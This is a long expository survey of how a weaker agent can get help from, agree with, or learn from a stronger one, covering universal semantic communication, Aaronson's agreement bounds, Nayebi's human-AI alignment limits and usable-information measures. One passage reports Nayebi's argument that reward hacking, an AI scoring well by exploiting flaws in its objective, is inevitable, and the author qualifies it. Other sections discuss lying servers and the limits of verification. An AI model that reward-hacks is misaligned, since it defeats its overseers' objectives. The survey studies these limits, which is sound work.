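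Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient protocol with a single prover lets a weak verifier check every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every one of a million answers from the oracle, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. If the computation can tolerate errors in 1 per cent of the answers, the verifier needs to check on the order of 100 of them, however many the computation uses. When people act as the oracle, asking several of them each question and taking the majority answer is one way to make a computation more robust.

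The robustness and stability conditions exclude mostly the same arguments. A long chain of reasoning in which every step is essential satisfies neither. If the steps are formal, a computer can check them, but a legal or ethical argument of this kind depends on judgements that nobody can write as formulas. Neither method guarantees that a weak verifier will recognise such an argument as sound.

A formal proof establishes only the formal claim. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will stand can have a supercomputer prove that it ran her simulation correctly, but she must decide whether the simulation describes the bridge accurately. Their protocol must also define in advance what each message means, which is impossible with a helper whose language she doesn't know.

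## Asking a more powerful agent for help without a shared language

A powerful helper can be honest and willing and still be useless to an agent that can't understand it. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), revised for a conference as *Universal Semantic Communication I* (2008), Juba and Sudan asked what a weak agent can get from such a helper. Their opening example is a radio message from an extraterrestrial, but they also had in mind a computer connected to a printer for which it has no driver. Their later papers call the agent that wants help the "user" and the helper the "server".

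Juba and Sudan study a user that needs help from a more powerful, helpful server but doesn't know its language. Cryptographers usually study the reverse problem: in an interactive proof, both parties know what every message means, but the verifier doesn't trust the prover. A user that both understood and trusted an all-powerful server could get the answer to any yes-or-no question. A user that understands the server but doesn't trust it can get answers only to questions in PSPACE. Juba and Sudan prove that a user that doesn't know a helpful server's language can get answers to exactly the same class of questions.

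The mathematician Hans Freudenthal had already designed Lincos, a language for radio messages to other civilisations, but it relied on recipients who thought much as humans do. Juba and Sudan wanted to assume less about the other agent, so they had to accept a weaker goal than shared meaning. If a user had the words for "left" and "right" the wrong way round, along with "clockwise", "anticlockwise" and every related pair, its conversation with the server might still make perfect sense to both of them. Juba and Sudan therefore require only that the user get the right answer, not that it learn what the server's words mean.

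### Which servers count as helpful

The user runs in polynomial time, can toss coins and wants to answer questions of one kind, such as whether the first player can force a win from a given Hex position. A server is helpful if some polynomial-time program can talk to it and answer each such question correctly with a probability of at least two thirds. The program translates the question into the server's language and the replies into a yes or a no.

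Under the definition, a server is helpful only if the same interpreter works regardless of what messages the server has already received. Suppose a server has a secret list of coin tosses, one for each message, and reverses its answer whenever the toss was tails. An interpreter with the first toss written into it could use the first reply, but it would fail if the user had already sent another message. This server isn't helpful, and neither is one that permanently stops responding after a single unintelligible message.

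A universal user gets the right answer from every helpful server in expected polynomial time, although the polynomial may depend on the server. With any other server, it gives a wrong answer with probability at most one third. Juba and Sudan's main theorem is that a universal user exists for every PSPACE-complete problem, such as Hex. These are the hardest problems in PSPACE.

### Trying interpreters and checking the answers

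Every interpreter is a program, so a user that goes through all possible programs must eventually reach the right one. With each candidate, the user tests both possible answers to its yes-or-no question. To test "yes", for example, it runs an interactive proof of the claim that "yes" is correct, with the server as the prover and the candidate program translating. If the proof succeeds, the user accepts the answer and stops. If both answers fail, it tries the next candidate.

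A helpful server may only know how to answer questions about Hex, whereas a prover has to send whatever messages the proof requires. Juba and Sudan solve this by having the user ask for the proof one bit at a time. A machine with polynomial memory can decide whether the next bit of the best prover's message is a 1. Since Hex is PSPACE-complete, the user can quickly turn that question into a Hex position with the same answer. The user asks the server about a long series of such positions and assembles the replies into a proof about the original position.

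A wrong interpreter usually produces gibberish, which fails the check. It can't make a wrong answer pass, because the check in an interactive proof works against any prover, including a server understood through the wrong interpreter. A wrong interpreter may sometimes produce a valid proof, but then the answer is right.

The user must make the check very reliable because it runs the check so often. In the small sum-check example, a false claim survived about 2 per cent of the time. If a million wrong interpreters each defended a false claim, about 20,000 would succeed. Requiring each to pass ten times in a row reduces the chance that any succeeds to less than one in a billion. The user also works on the problem by itself, using a slow, exponential-time method, in case the server is useless.

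### Why a more powerful server adds nothing

Some servers might be able to answer questions outside PSPACE, such as whether a given program will ever stop, which no computer can answer in every case. Juba and Sudan prove that a universal user can't benefit from this. For any problem outside PSPACE and any program the user might run, there is a helpful server with which that program fails to solve the problem. The theorem applies when the user makes no assumptions about language, so a user that might meet a particular server might also meet any version of it that uses a code that is quick to compute and reverse.

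Suppose a misleading server could get a universal user to accept a wrong answer. Another server could give the same replies to nearly all messages but answer correctly when a message begins with a certain long code word. This second server is helpful, because a program that knew the code word could use it. But a user that is very unlikely to try the code word would see only the misleading replies. A universal user therefore has to be safe even with servers that lie, which makes it a verifier in an interactive proof, and such verifiers can handle only problems in PSPACE.

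The user therefore can't relax its checks just because the server means well, and Juba and Sudan advise checking even a trusted server. *Compatibility among Diversity* (Juba, 2013) generalizes this result by showing that if a way of checking success is safe with every helpful server, it is safe with every server, helpful or not.

The theorem doesn't settle the case of problems that are in PSPACE but aren't complete. Juba and Sudan (2010), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, show that a universal user exists exactly when both "yes" and "no" answers have interactive proofs in which the prover only needs to be able to answer questions of the same kind. The proof that a number isn't a square, described in the previous section, meets half of this condition, because its prover only has to tell squares from non-squares.

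### What the search costs

The universal user's running time is polynomial in the length of the question, but it also depends on how long the search for an interpreter takes. If the right interpreter is a 20-bit program, the user may have to try about a million candidates of that length, and each additional bit doubles the number. The times below assume the user can test 1,000 candidates a second.

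| Length of interpreter | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 bits | about 1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 bits | about 1 trillion | 35 years |
| 50 bits | about 1,000 trillion | 36,000 years |

Twenty bits is less than three letters of ordinary text. Even a very small program of one kilobyte has about 8,000 bits.

The table also leaves out that the user doesn't know how long to run each candidate. In the schedule Juba and Sudan use for their proof, each program on the list gets half as much time as the one before, so the user would wait unimaginably long to reach the millionth program. They mention another schedule whose running time grows by only a constant factor for each extra bit of the interpreter, though it grows faster with the length of the question.

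No universal user can avoid an exponential search. Suppose each server ignores all messages that don't begin with its own $k$-bit password. Each server is still helpful, because a program containing its password could use it. If a user stops before trying most of the passwords, some server will have sent it only blank replies. The user must still answer correctly when paired with that server, so it would have to solve the problem without help. That is impossible unless randomised polynomial-time programs can solve every problem in PSPACE, which hardly anyone believes.

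Someone who knew both machines could give the user the right interpreter, as a manufacturer does by supplying a printer driver. The computation the user needs would then grow only polynomially with the interpreter's length.

### Guessing what the server expects

Nobody expects a universal user to break into a server whose owner chose a random password to keep strangers out. But a server may require a particular string even though its designer didn't mean to exclude anyone. PostScript printers, for example, require files to start with "%!PS-Adobe". Those ten characters are 80 bits, so a blind search could take $10^{24}$ attempts, yet anyone who knew about printers would try them early. In their 2010 paper, Juba and Sudan use probabilities to describe this difference.

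The server's designer has in mind a range of users, represented by a probability distribution $Q$ over user programs. The server is efficient by its own standards if a program drawn from $Q$ usually gets what it wants quickly. The user has its own distribution $P$ over the programs that it thinks a typical server would accept. The agreement between the two is their overlap:

$$\alpha(P,Q)=\sum_{\omega}\min\{P(\omega),Q(\omega)\}$$

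For example, if the designer gives three formats probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent and the user gives them 10, 30 and 60, the agreement is 50 per cent. The user draws programs at random from $P$ instead of going through them in order. Juba and Sudan prove that the user's running time is then at most polynomial in $1/\alpha$ and the time the server's intended users take. A user who gave the PostScript opening a probability of 1 per cent would need about 100 draws to find it.

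The user can also combine different guesses about what is natural. If it gives half its probability to each of two distributions, its agreement with the server is at least half of what either would have achieved alone. Juba and Sudan also describe a server that can work with exponentially many user programs, because each user begins by announcing the kind of problem in which it will phrase its questions. They compare this with a USB device that identifies itself when plugged in. But the announcement must use a fixed notation that both sides already know, so this server still relies on a small shared language.

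Juba and Vempala (2011), in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, show that some shared expectation is unavoidable. Suppose that for any distribution from which a user draws its attempts, there is a server with which each attempt has at most a one-in-a-million chance of success. The user then needs at least 333,000 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding with every server. Approximately the same bound holds for users that adapt as they go, provided the servers all look much the same until an attempt succeeds. Juba says that nobody yet knows how to design servers that work well with a natural, broad range of users on non-trivial tasks. The 2010 theorem therefore explains why good guesses help but gives little guidance on making them.

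### Learning from failed attempts

A user that rejects one interpreter at a time learns very little from each failure. Juba and Vempala consider when the user can learn more, in a setting where it faces an endless series of short tasks. In each task, the user receives a message, replies, and finds out whether the reply worked. Some rule from a known class always gives a good reply.

They prove that this is essentially the same problem as online learning, in which a program repeatedly predicts the value of an unknown function and finds out after each prediction whether it was right. Any learner that makes at most $m$ mistakes can serve as a universal user that makes at most $m+1$ errors, and a universal user can serve as a learner in the same way.

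If every reply is a yes or a no, the user can learn quickly by following the majority of the rules it has not yet eliminated. With a million possible rules, it would make at most 20 mistakes. The unlimited opponent used the same method against a finite automaton in matching pennies. Other methods need far less computing for some classes of rules.

One such class is the linear threshold rules, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and give the reply "yes" if the total reaches a certain level. With ten inputs and whole-number weights and thresholds between −511 and 511, there are about $10^{33}$ combinations. Juba and Vempala's bound limits the number of mistakes to around a thousand, ignoring constant factors, and each reply takes polynomial time.

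This approach stops working when there are many possible replies, because learning that one is wrong rules out very little. Suppose each message and each correct reply has 20 bits, and each bit of the reply depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions of the message is odd or even. If the user learns only whether its whole reply was right, it makes more than 524,000 errors in the worst case. If the feedback also identifies one wrong bit, the user makes at most 400 errors while learning the rule.

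Even for yes-or-no replies, most natural classes of more complicated rules cannot be learned efficiently if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The method is therefore fast only for very simple rules or when the feedback is detailed. Juba suggests that real devices could often provide such feedback, for instance by reporting how far off a wrong result was.

### Goals other than computing an answer

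The original theorem applies only to a user that wants a hard problem solved, and it assumes a server that can solve PSPACE-complete problems. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) called that assumption unrealistic and began to extend the theory to other goals. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) gave the theory a more general form.

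They add a third party, the environment, which represents everything outside the user and the server. A referee looks at the environment and decides whether the user has achieved its goal. When the goal is to print a page, for example, the referee checks what comes out of the printer. The referee is only part of the definition, and the user may not be able to see its verdict. What the user needs is a way of sensing success, which must have two properties:

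- Safety: if the user is failing, it eventually gets a negative signal.
- Viability: with a suitable strategy, the user eventually gets only positive signals.

A signal that is always positive is viable but unsafe, and one that is always negative is safe but not viable. In the original theorem, the interactive proof provided the signal. The main result of Goldreich and colleagues is that a single strategy works with every possible server if the user has safe sensing and, for each server, some strategy achieves the goal with positive signals. As before, the single strategy tries the candidate strategies in turn and drops each one when the signal turns negative.

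This result doesn't require a gap in computing power. A computer asks a printer for help because the printer can put ink on paper, even though its processor is weaker. In the original setting, the user wanted only a computation, so the server had to compute something the user couldn't. In general, it is enough for the server to know or do something the user can't know or do alone.

Juba and Sudan's 2007 paper also suggests how two equally powerful agents could test whether they understand each other. One sends a program for a one-way function $f$ and asks the other to choose a random $x$, send $f(x)$, and then send $x$. If applying $f$ to the second reply gives the first, the sender can conclude that the other understood at least the instruction to compute $f$, because finding an $x$ to fit the first reply afterwards would have been too hard.

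If the user must achieve a goal once and then stop, some form of safe and viable sensing is both necessary and sufficient. In an endless series of tasks, the user may fail any finite number of times and still count as successful. It can therefore act on its best guess immediately and change its mind later, and it can achieve some goals of this kind without any useful feedback.

Juba applies the theory to computers on a network whose message format changes. The internet's basic protocol, IP, doesn't confirm that a message arrived or that the recipient decoded it correctly. TCP, which usually runs on top of IP, already has acknowledgements that could confirm arrival. To check the decoding, the sender could attach a short code computed from the message, which would almost certainly fail to match if the recipient had decoded the message wrongly. If the new format differs from the old one only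 by a short patch, the computer can search for the patch instead of a whole new program. A 20-bit patch to an 8,000-bit program would bring the search back to about a million candidates.

Goldreich and colleagues offer their universal strategies as proof that the task is possible, and don't recommend building them. *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022), a survey of engineering research, says that the theory can guide the design of only very simple systems, such as a server and a printer, but that later work on goal-oriented communication built on it.

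### What the theory leaves out

The user has to be able to tell whether it is succeeding. In *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, Sudan gives the example of a tourist who asks for directions in a city whose language he doesn't know. He can try one interpretation after another until he reaches his destination, but only if he recognises it when he gets there. Many requests for advice can't be checked this way. Someone who asks how to store nuclear waste safely for 10,000 years can't wait to see whether she understood the answer.

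Trying interpretations can also be dangerous. The definition of a helpful server assumes that nothing the user says will permanently ruin its chances of getting help, much as Gilboa and Samet's connected automata can always return to a state they have left. But a tourist who misinterprets directions and walks off a cliff can't try another interpretation. The user would need to know which attempts were safe before it understood the server, and the theory gives it no general way to find out.

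The theory also offers little help to a user whose server has its own goals. Goldreich and colleagues do consider two parties that each have a goal, and show how to reduce this case to one with a user and a server. But Juba and Sudan's 2008 paper claims only that communication is feasible if the parties' goals are compatible. A server that withholds its answers until the user pays for them isn't helpful under the original definition, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it. Checking answers protects the user from accepting false ones, but it doesn't force the server to cooperate or prevent it from using what it learns from the questions.

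Success at a task also doesn't show that the two agents mean the same things by their words. Juba accepts this and cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that more than one translation of a language can fit how its speakers talk and behave. Juba says linguists would call the subject of his theory pragmatics, the study of how people use language, rather than semantics. Goldreich and colleagues defend their approach with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a builder who calls out "slab" and an assistant who brings one. On this view, the word's meaning lies in what the two achieve by using it.

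This is a reasonable account of the builder's one-word order, but an interpretation that works for one goal may fail for the next. A user that has "left" and "right" reversed could discuss geometry with the server without a mistake, then take a wrong turn the first time it asked for directions. Sudan points out that a tourist learns only the words that come up when he asks for directions, and argues that this isn't a failure of communication because he doesn't need the others. But if he later needs a doctor, he will have to start searching again for the right words.

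## Reaching agreement when one party reasons faster

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that honest, rational agents who start from the same beliefs can't knowingly go on disagreeing. His theorem assumes that both agents draw every conclusion that follows from what they hear, however much computing that takes. Later researchers asked how long two agents would have to talk to reach agreement, how much each would have to compute, and what happens if one is a person and the other a much faster machine.

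### How two estimates come to match

Suppose Alice and Bob want to know the chance that a seedling will survive the winter. They agree that good soil adds two thirds to the chance and mild weather adds one third. They also agree that good soil and mild weather each have a probability of one half, independently of each other. Alice has tested the soil and found it good, and Bob has seen a reliable forecast of a harsh winter. Neither knows what the other has found, and they tell each other only their estimates.

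| | Alice's estimate | Bob's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before they speak | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| After Alice announces 5/6 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| After Bob announces 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Alice would have said 1/6 if the soil were bad, so Bob learns from her number that it is good. He would have answered 1 if the forecast were mild, so she learns from his number that it is harsh. If the conversation had stopped after Alice's message, her estimate would still be 5/6. The formula behind the example comes from Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement*, which uses it to show that both sides may have to speak.

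Alice and Bob's common prior is the set of beliefs they shared before either saw any evidence. A fact is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. By Aumann's theorem, if two agents have a common prior and their current estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal.

We can see why by grouping all the situations their common knowledge leaves open according to the evidence Alice would have in each. Her estimate is $p$ in every group because $p$ is common knowledge, so the average over all the situations is $p$. Grouping the same situations by Bob's evidence gives an average of $q$, his estimate. Both averages use the same prior, so $p = q$.

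The economist Robin Hanson showed that an agent who announces an estimate should expect the other's next estimate to equal it on average, though real arguments rarely go this way. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent, and Alice then replies with an estimate of 90 per cent. As Aaronson points out, she should expect her reply to move Bob to about 90 per cent, not 10 or 15.

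### How many messages it takes

Alice and Bob could always agree by telling each other everything they know, but that might take a lifetime. Aaronson began by suspecting that the length of the conversation was a real obstacle, and proved that it isn't. If two agents with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, they will agree to within $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$, after at most

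$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. To agree within 1/4 with a probability of at least 3/4, they need no more than 64. To agree within 0.1 with a probability of at least 0.9, they need no more than 1,000.

The proof tracks the average squared error of the estimates. When Bob revises his estimate after hearing Alice's, his error becomes lower than hers by the average squared difference between the two estimates. As long as the two estimates have at least a $\delta$ chance of differing by more than $\varepsilon$, each message therefore lowers the error by more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, which limits the number of messages.

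The amount of evidence doesn't appear in the bound, because more evidence doesn't increase the possible error in a number between 0 and 1. Agreeing is also easier than finding the right answer, because Alice and Bob only have to match each other. If each had $n$ bits of evidence and they wanted the value that all of it implied, they would in general have to exchange about $n$ bits.

An exact estimate could have infinitely many digits, so Aaronson also gives a version with short messages. Each agent reports only whether its estimate is higher than, lower than or about the same as that of an imagined listener who hears the conversation but has no evidence of his own. The bound rises to $3072/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages of two bits each. For agreement within 1/4 with probability 3/4, that is 196,608 messages, or about 49 kilobytes. Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant.

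The probability $\delta$ comes from the agents' own prior, so the theorem shows that both expect to agree when the conversation starts. If their prior describes the world badly, the conversation could take much longer than they expect.

### Imitating a perfect reasoner

A short conversation is of little use if each message takes a billion years to work out. With 10,000 bits of evidence, there are $2^{10000}$ possible situations to average over. Hanson used the name "Bayesian wannabes" for agents who understand what a perfect reasoner would do but lack the computing power to do it. Aaronson assumes only that such agents can work out the quantity in question for any fully described situation, and can draw random situations from the beliefs either of them held before the conversation.

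He also had to rule out trivial agreement, since two agents who ignored their evidence and both said 1/3 would agree at once. He therefore requires the agents to imitate perfect reasoners so well that a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees all the evidence and the whole conversation, can hardly tell the difference.

To interpret Alice's number, Bob has to consider what she would have said in other situations. He samples situations, then for each one samples those Alice would consider possible, then for each of those samples the ones he would consider possible, and so on, with one level for each message. These samples form a tree with about $K^R$ situations, where $K$ is the number of branches at each point and $R$ is the number of messages. Bob gives most weight to the branches that fit what he has heard.

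Both agents also add a little random noise to every number they send. Without the noise, a perfect reasoner's message might depend on whether an estimate fell just above or just below a threshold, which sampling can't determine.

The number of operations doesn't depend on the amount of evidence, but it is of the order of

$$\exp\left(\frac{8\ln(550/\varepsilon)}{\delta^3\varepsilon^6}+\frac{4\ln(1/\zeta)}{\delta\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

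where $\zeta$ is the advantage over guessing that the referee may have. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 1/2, the agents exchange at most 16 messages, but Aaronson calculates that they need more than $2^{36864}$ operations. That number has over 11,000 digits.

Most of this work is wasted because the agents can't directly draw situations that fit the messages so far. They generate an enormous number of situations and keep the few that fit. Aaronson expects that real agents could do better and conjectures that the exponent can be lowered, but he leaves open whether a practical method exists.

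If Bob, the weaker agent, has enough computing power for the imitation, the gap in computing power has almost no effect on the conversation. Even with unlimited computing power, Alice could hardly tell from Bob's messages that he was only sampling, and her own messages would be nearly the same whether or not she knew he was.

However, the assumption about sampling rules out the kind of gap between the two owners of the encrypted file. To draw a random situation that fits the file, the person with the slower computer would have to find a key that turns it into readable text, which he can't do in time. Hanson proved in 2003 that, under certain assumptions, Bayesian wannabes who knowingly disagree about the world must also disagree about something that doesn't depend on the state of the world, such as the result of a long calculation. Exchanging evidence can't settle a dispute like that, so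 one party has to do the calculation or check the other's.

### People and AI systems that start from different beliefs

In Aaronson's model, neither the number of messages nor the amount of evidence prevents agreement, so he looked to the assumption of a common prior to explain lasting disagreements. Hanson and another economist, Tyler Cowen, had argued that different priors are hard to justify. They reasoned that two people had the same prior before whatever first made their priors differ, so the difference is one of experience. Aaronson answers that nothing in physics or biology requires a common prior, and that having different priors is part of what makes two people different. An AI system and its user have even less reason to start from the same prior.

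Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops this assumption. In his model, $N$ agents, some of them people and some AI systems, have to agree on $M$ tasks. Each task has up to $D$ possible states and one quantity between 0 and 1 to estimate. The agents exchange messages until they can construct a common prior, and then continue by Aaronson's method. With unlimited computing power, they need at most on the order of

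$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages. The number of states now matters, although it didn't in Aaronson's theorem. A task described by 100 yes-or-no features has about $10^{30}$ states, so the first term alone would make the conversation impossibly long. Nayebi proves that this cost is unavoidable in the worst case if the agents first build a common prior in the way he describes and no single bit favours one state over another by more than a fixed factor. Aaronson's short conversations therefore seem to depend heavily on the prior that the agents share at the start.

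For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi gives people and AI systems different times for the same two operations, evaluating a situation and sampling one. Let $T$ be the sum of these times over all the agents. If they already share a prior, the total time is at most on the order of

$$M\,T\,B^{\,9M^2N^7/(\delta\varepsilon)^2},$$

where $B$ is the number of branches at each point of the sampling tree. Without a shared prior, there is another term that grows exponentially with $D$.

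Suppose one person and one AI system have a single task, and the two operations together take the person ten seconds and the AI a hundredth of a second. Then $T$ is 10.01 seconds. An infinitely fast AI would reduce $T$ by only 0.1 per cent, whereas a person who worked ten times faster would reduce it by almost 90 per cent, so $T$ depends almost entirely on the slower party. But if $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 1/2, $B$ must be at least 80 and the exponent is 18,432, so the factor that multiplies $T$ has about 35,000 digits. Making both the person and the AI a million times faster would remove only six digits from the total time.

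These upper bounds are very loose for two agents. If the agents must also pass for perfect reasoners, Nayebi's estimate for the same tolerances is a number with about 19 trillion digits, while Aaronson's formula gives one with fewer than 13,000 digits. Nayebi's bound covers any number of agents and the least favourable network for their messages, so we can infer little from it about how hard agreement is for one person and one machine.

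His lower bound for sampling is more informative. In the worst case, any method based on these trees needs a number of samples exponential in $D$ before the first message. Rare events cause the difficulty, because an agent has to sample about a million situations to have a good chance of seeing a one-in-a-million hazard. Nayebi concludes that "reward hacking", in which an AI system scores well by exploiting flaws in its objective, is inevitable when there are very many states. The bound shows that samples will miss rare states, but not that a system will find and exploit them. It does support his advice to concentrate checks on the most dangerous situations.

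### When there is too much to agree on

Nayebi also proves that some sets of tasks require at least on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits of communication, whatever method the agents use. More computing power can't reduce this number, because the bound applies only to what the agents tell each other. He concludes that trying to agree on all human values will fail, and that people should settle on a short list of values.

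The bound rises only in proportion to the number of tasks, so it becomes a barrier only when the list is very long. In the worst case that Aaronson gives for two agents, each knows one number and they have to agree on the average. To get within 0.01 of each other with 90 per cent probability, each must send at least five bits. A person doing this for a million unrelated quantities, answering one yes-or-no question every ten seconds, would need 19 months without a break. The AI could send its half almost instantly but would still have to wait for the person's answers, so the person's speed would determine the total time.

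Human values may be related to one another. If a person's judgements about a million cases follow from a few principles, agreeing on the principles could take far fewer messages than agreeing on each case separately.

### Agreement without perfect reasoning

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) look for methods that real computers can run. They require forms of calibration instead of perfect reasoning. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. The parties don't need to share a prior, or even have one.

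Suppose an AI system and a doctor predict whether a treatment will work for each of many patients. Take the patients for whom the AI said 80 per cent and the doctor, after hearing this, said 60. If the treatment works for 60 per cent of them, the AI was too confident in these cases. An AI whose predictions were calibrated given the doctor's replies would have moved to 60 per cent, lowering its average squared error from 0.28 to 0.24. This reduction of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 difference between the two predictions. The same relationship limits the number of messages in Aaronson's theorem, but this example uses recorded outcomes instead of a prior.

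The choice of calibration measure affects what an algorithm can achieve. If an adversary picks the outcomes, no forecaster can keep the usual measure, expected calibration error, to order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Collina and colleagues mention newer measures that avoid some of its faults, such as the distance to calibration, which is how far the forecasts would have to move to become calibrated. For conversations in which one party states the action it would take rather than a probability, they use a variant called decision calibration.

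A person can check whether a system's past forecasts were calibrated even if the system computes far more than she can, because the check is mostly counting. She needs many similar cases with known outcomes, and there is no such record for a question like how far the sea will have risen by 2100.

Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin in secret and estimate the chance that the two results match. Each says 1/2, and neither learns anything from the other. Their forecasts are calibrated and agree at once, although they could find out whether the coins match by telling each other their results.

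*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) notes that the earlier work doesn't address whether the agreed prediction uses both parties' evidence. It adds theorems on this question for protocols whose communication doesn't increase with the number of features in the data. No such guarantee can cover the two-coin example if the parties exchange only estimates, because the estimates in that example carry no information.

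### What an agreed number leaves open

Bob could infer what the soil was like from Alice's number because she had only two possible numbers to announce. If she had run a simulation with thousands of variables, he could adopt her estimate without learning which variables mattered. He would then have to ask her again if someone moved the seedling to a greenhouse. Aumann's theorem holds even if neither agent knows what evidence the other has.

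Agents can agree and still be wrong. If Alice and Bob both overrate good soil, they will converge just as quickly on a number that is too high. Aaronson says it is hard to prove anything about agents whose shared prior is mistaken, because the true situation may be one that both consider almost impossible.

The theorems of Aumann, Aaronson and Nayebi also assume honest reports. Suppose the soil is bad and Alice wants to sell the seedling. She announces 5/6, and Bob, who expects a harsh winter, raises his estimate from 1/3 to 2/3. Alice then says 2/3 as well, and the conversation looks exactly like the honest one, though the seedling has no chance of surviving. Bob reasoned correctly, and a faster computer wouldn't have helped him. Interactive proofs protect a verifier from a lying prover, but only for claims that can be suitably formalized. A calibration record would expose a seller who lied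 regularly, but it wouldn't protect Bob from one who had been honest about a thousand cheap seedlings and then lied about the first expensive one.

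## What a weaker agent can learn from a stronger one's messages

Suppose a sender tosses a coin 128 times and feeds the results, called the seed, into a pseudorandom generator that stretches them to a million bits. Two readers receive the million bits and know which generator the sender used. One has unlimited computing power and can try every seed. After about 150 bits, only one seed is likely to fit, and this reader can then predict the rest of the string without a mistake. The other has an ordinary computer and can't search $2^{128}$ seeds. If the generator is secure, this reader can predict each new bit only about as well as a coin toss.

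Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of information describes only the first reader. It measures a message by its entropy, the average of $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the message that arrives. The string can take at most $2^{128}$ values, so its entropy is at most 128 bits. To the second reader, its entropy appears to be a million bits. If the sender then tells him the seed, he can generate the whole string, so a 128-bit message removes a million bits of uncertainty.

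### Information that a reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure a message by how much it improves a particular reader's predictions. The reader has to assign probabilities to the possible values of an unknown $Y$, and may use only rules from a fixed class, such as those his computer can run in a second. If he gave probability $p$ to the value that turns out to be true, his penalty is $\log_2(1/p)$. Let $L_0$ be the lowest average penalty that any rule in the class achieves without the message, and $L_1$ the lowest with it. The usable information in the message is the difference:

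$$\text{usable information}=L_0-L_1$$

For a yes-or-no question with even odds, the penalty without a message is 1 bit. If the best rule in the class turns the message into an answer that is right 90 per cent of the time, the average penalty falls to 0.47 bits, so the message contains 0.53 bits of usable information. If the class contains every possible rule, the formula gives Shannon's measure.

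Usable information is never negative, because the reader can always ignore the message. But a single message can still mislead, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for individual cases that can fall below zero. For example, a reader who gave the true answer a 50 per cent chance before the message and a 10 per cent chance after it has lost 2.3 bits.

In Shannon's theory, no computation on a message can increase the information it carries about $Y$, but computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with RSA. A reader with unlimited computing power learns as much from the encrypted text as from the plain one, but a program that analyses ordinary language learns almost nothing until someone decrypts the text.

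A stronger agent can sometimes help a weaker one just by reordering data. The small automaton in an earlier example couldn't tell whether the number of positions where two 40-bit strings both had a 1 was odd or even, because it had no room to store the first string. If a stronger agent rearranges the 80 bits so that each bit of the first string comes directly before the matching bit of the second, an automaton with six states can find the answer. It only has to remember the latest bit and whether the count so far is odd or even. The usable information rises from almost nothing to almost one bit, even though the stronger agent hasn't added any facts or stated the answer.

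An explanation of this kind is a computation the stronger agent does for the listener. The listener may still need to check it. In the simplest form of RSA, someone who receives the decrypted text can encrypt it again with the public key and compare the result with the original ciphertext. The small automaton, however, can't check whether the stronger agent rearranged the bits honestly.

The definition leaves out the work of finding the best rule, the same gap that let Bob use a table of factors in the factoring game. If the class contains every polynomial-time program and the sender always uses the same RSA key, one of those programs has the private key written into it, so the encrypted text counts as usable. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a class of language-processing functions for their example. Using a new key for every message would also avoid it.

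### Structure and noise

Calculating usable information requires choosing the question $Y$ in advance, but a student reading a textbook doesn't know which questions will come up later. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead ask how much structure a reader with limited computing time can find in the data as a whole. They call this amount the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity".

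The reader looks for a program $P$ that runs within a time limit $T$ and gives a probability to every possible version of the data. Describing the data then takes $|P|$ bits for the program itself, plus $\log_2(1/P(X))$ bits for whatever the program fails to predict. The best program has the smallest average total:

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\bigl\{|P|+\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\bigr\}$$

The length of $P^*$ is the epiplexity, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this reader. Finzi and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time reader finds almost no structure in the output of a secure generator, and almost as much randomness as the output has bits. The program can't contain the seed because the reader has to choose the program before the sender draws the seed.

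Conway's Game of Life gives a different result. Cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules, forming small shapes that drift and collide in regular ways. Suppose a million-bit string records the grid at moments so far apart that a weaker reader can't compute each state from the one before. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| Program | Length of program | Bits it fails to predict | Total |
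|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Tracks the moving shapes | 50,000 | 600,000 | 650,000 |
| Runs the rules from the start | 2,000 | 300 | 2,300 |

The weaker reader does best to track the shapes, so the epiplexity for him is 50,000 bits. A reader fast enough to run the rules needs only the short program and the 300 bits of the starting position. The weaker reader therefore has more structure to learn from the string, because he has to make up for slow calculation by knowing how the shapes behave. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies this to markets. A model can learn about risk from a simulated crisis if it receives only the simulator's output, but the epiplexity can fall sharply if the model also receives the code.

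If one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues can prove only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a million bits, the logarithm is about 20, which is tiny compared with what large AI models seem to learn. In practice, they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks and adding up how far the prediction error is above its final level throughout training. The estimate depends on the network, and a high value doesn't mean the learned structure will help with any particular task.

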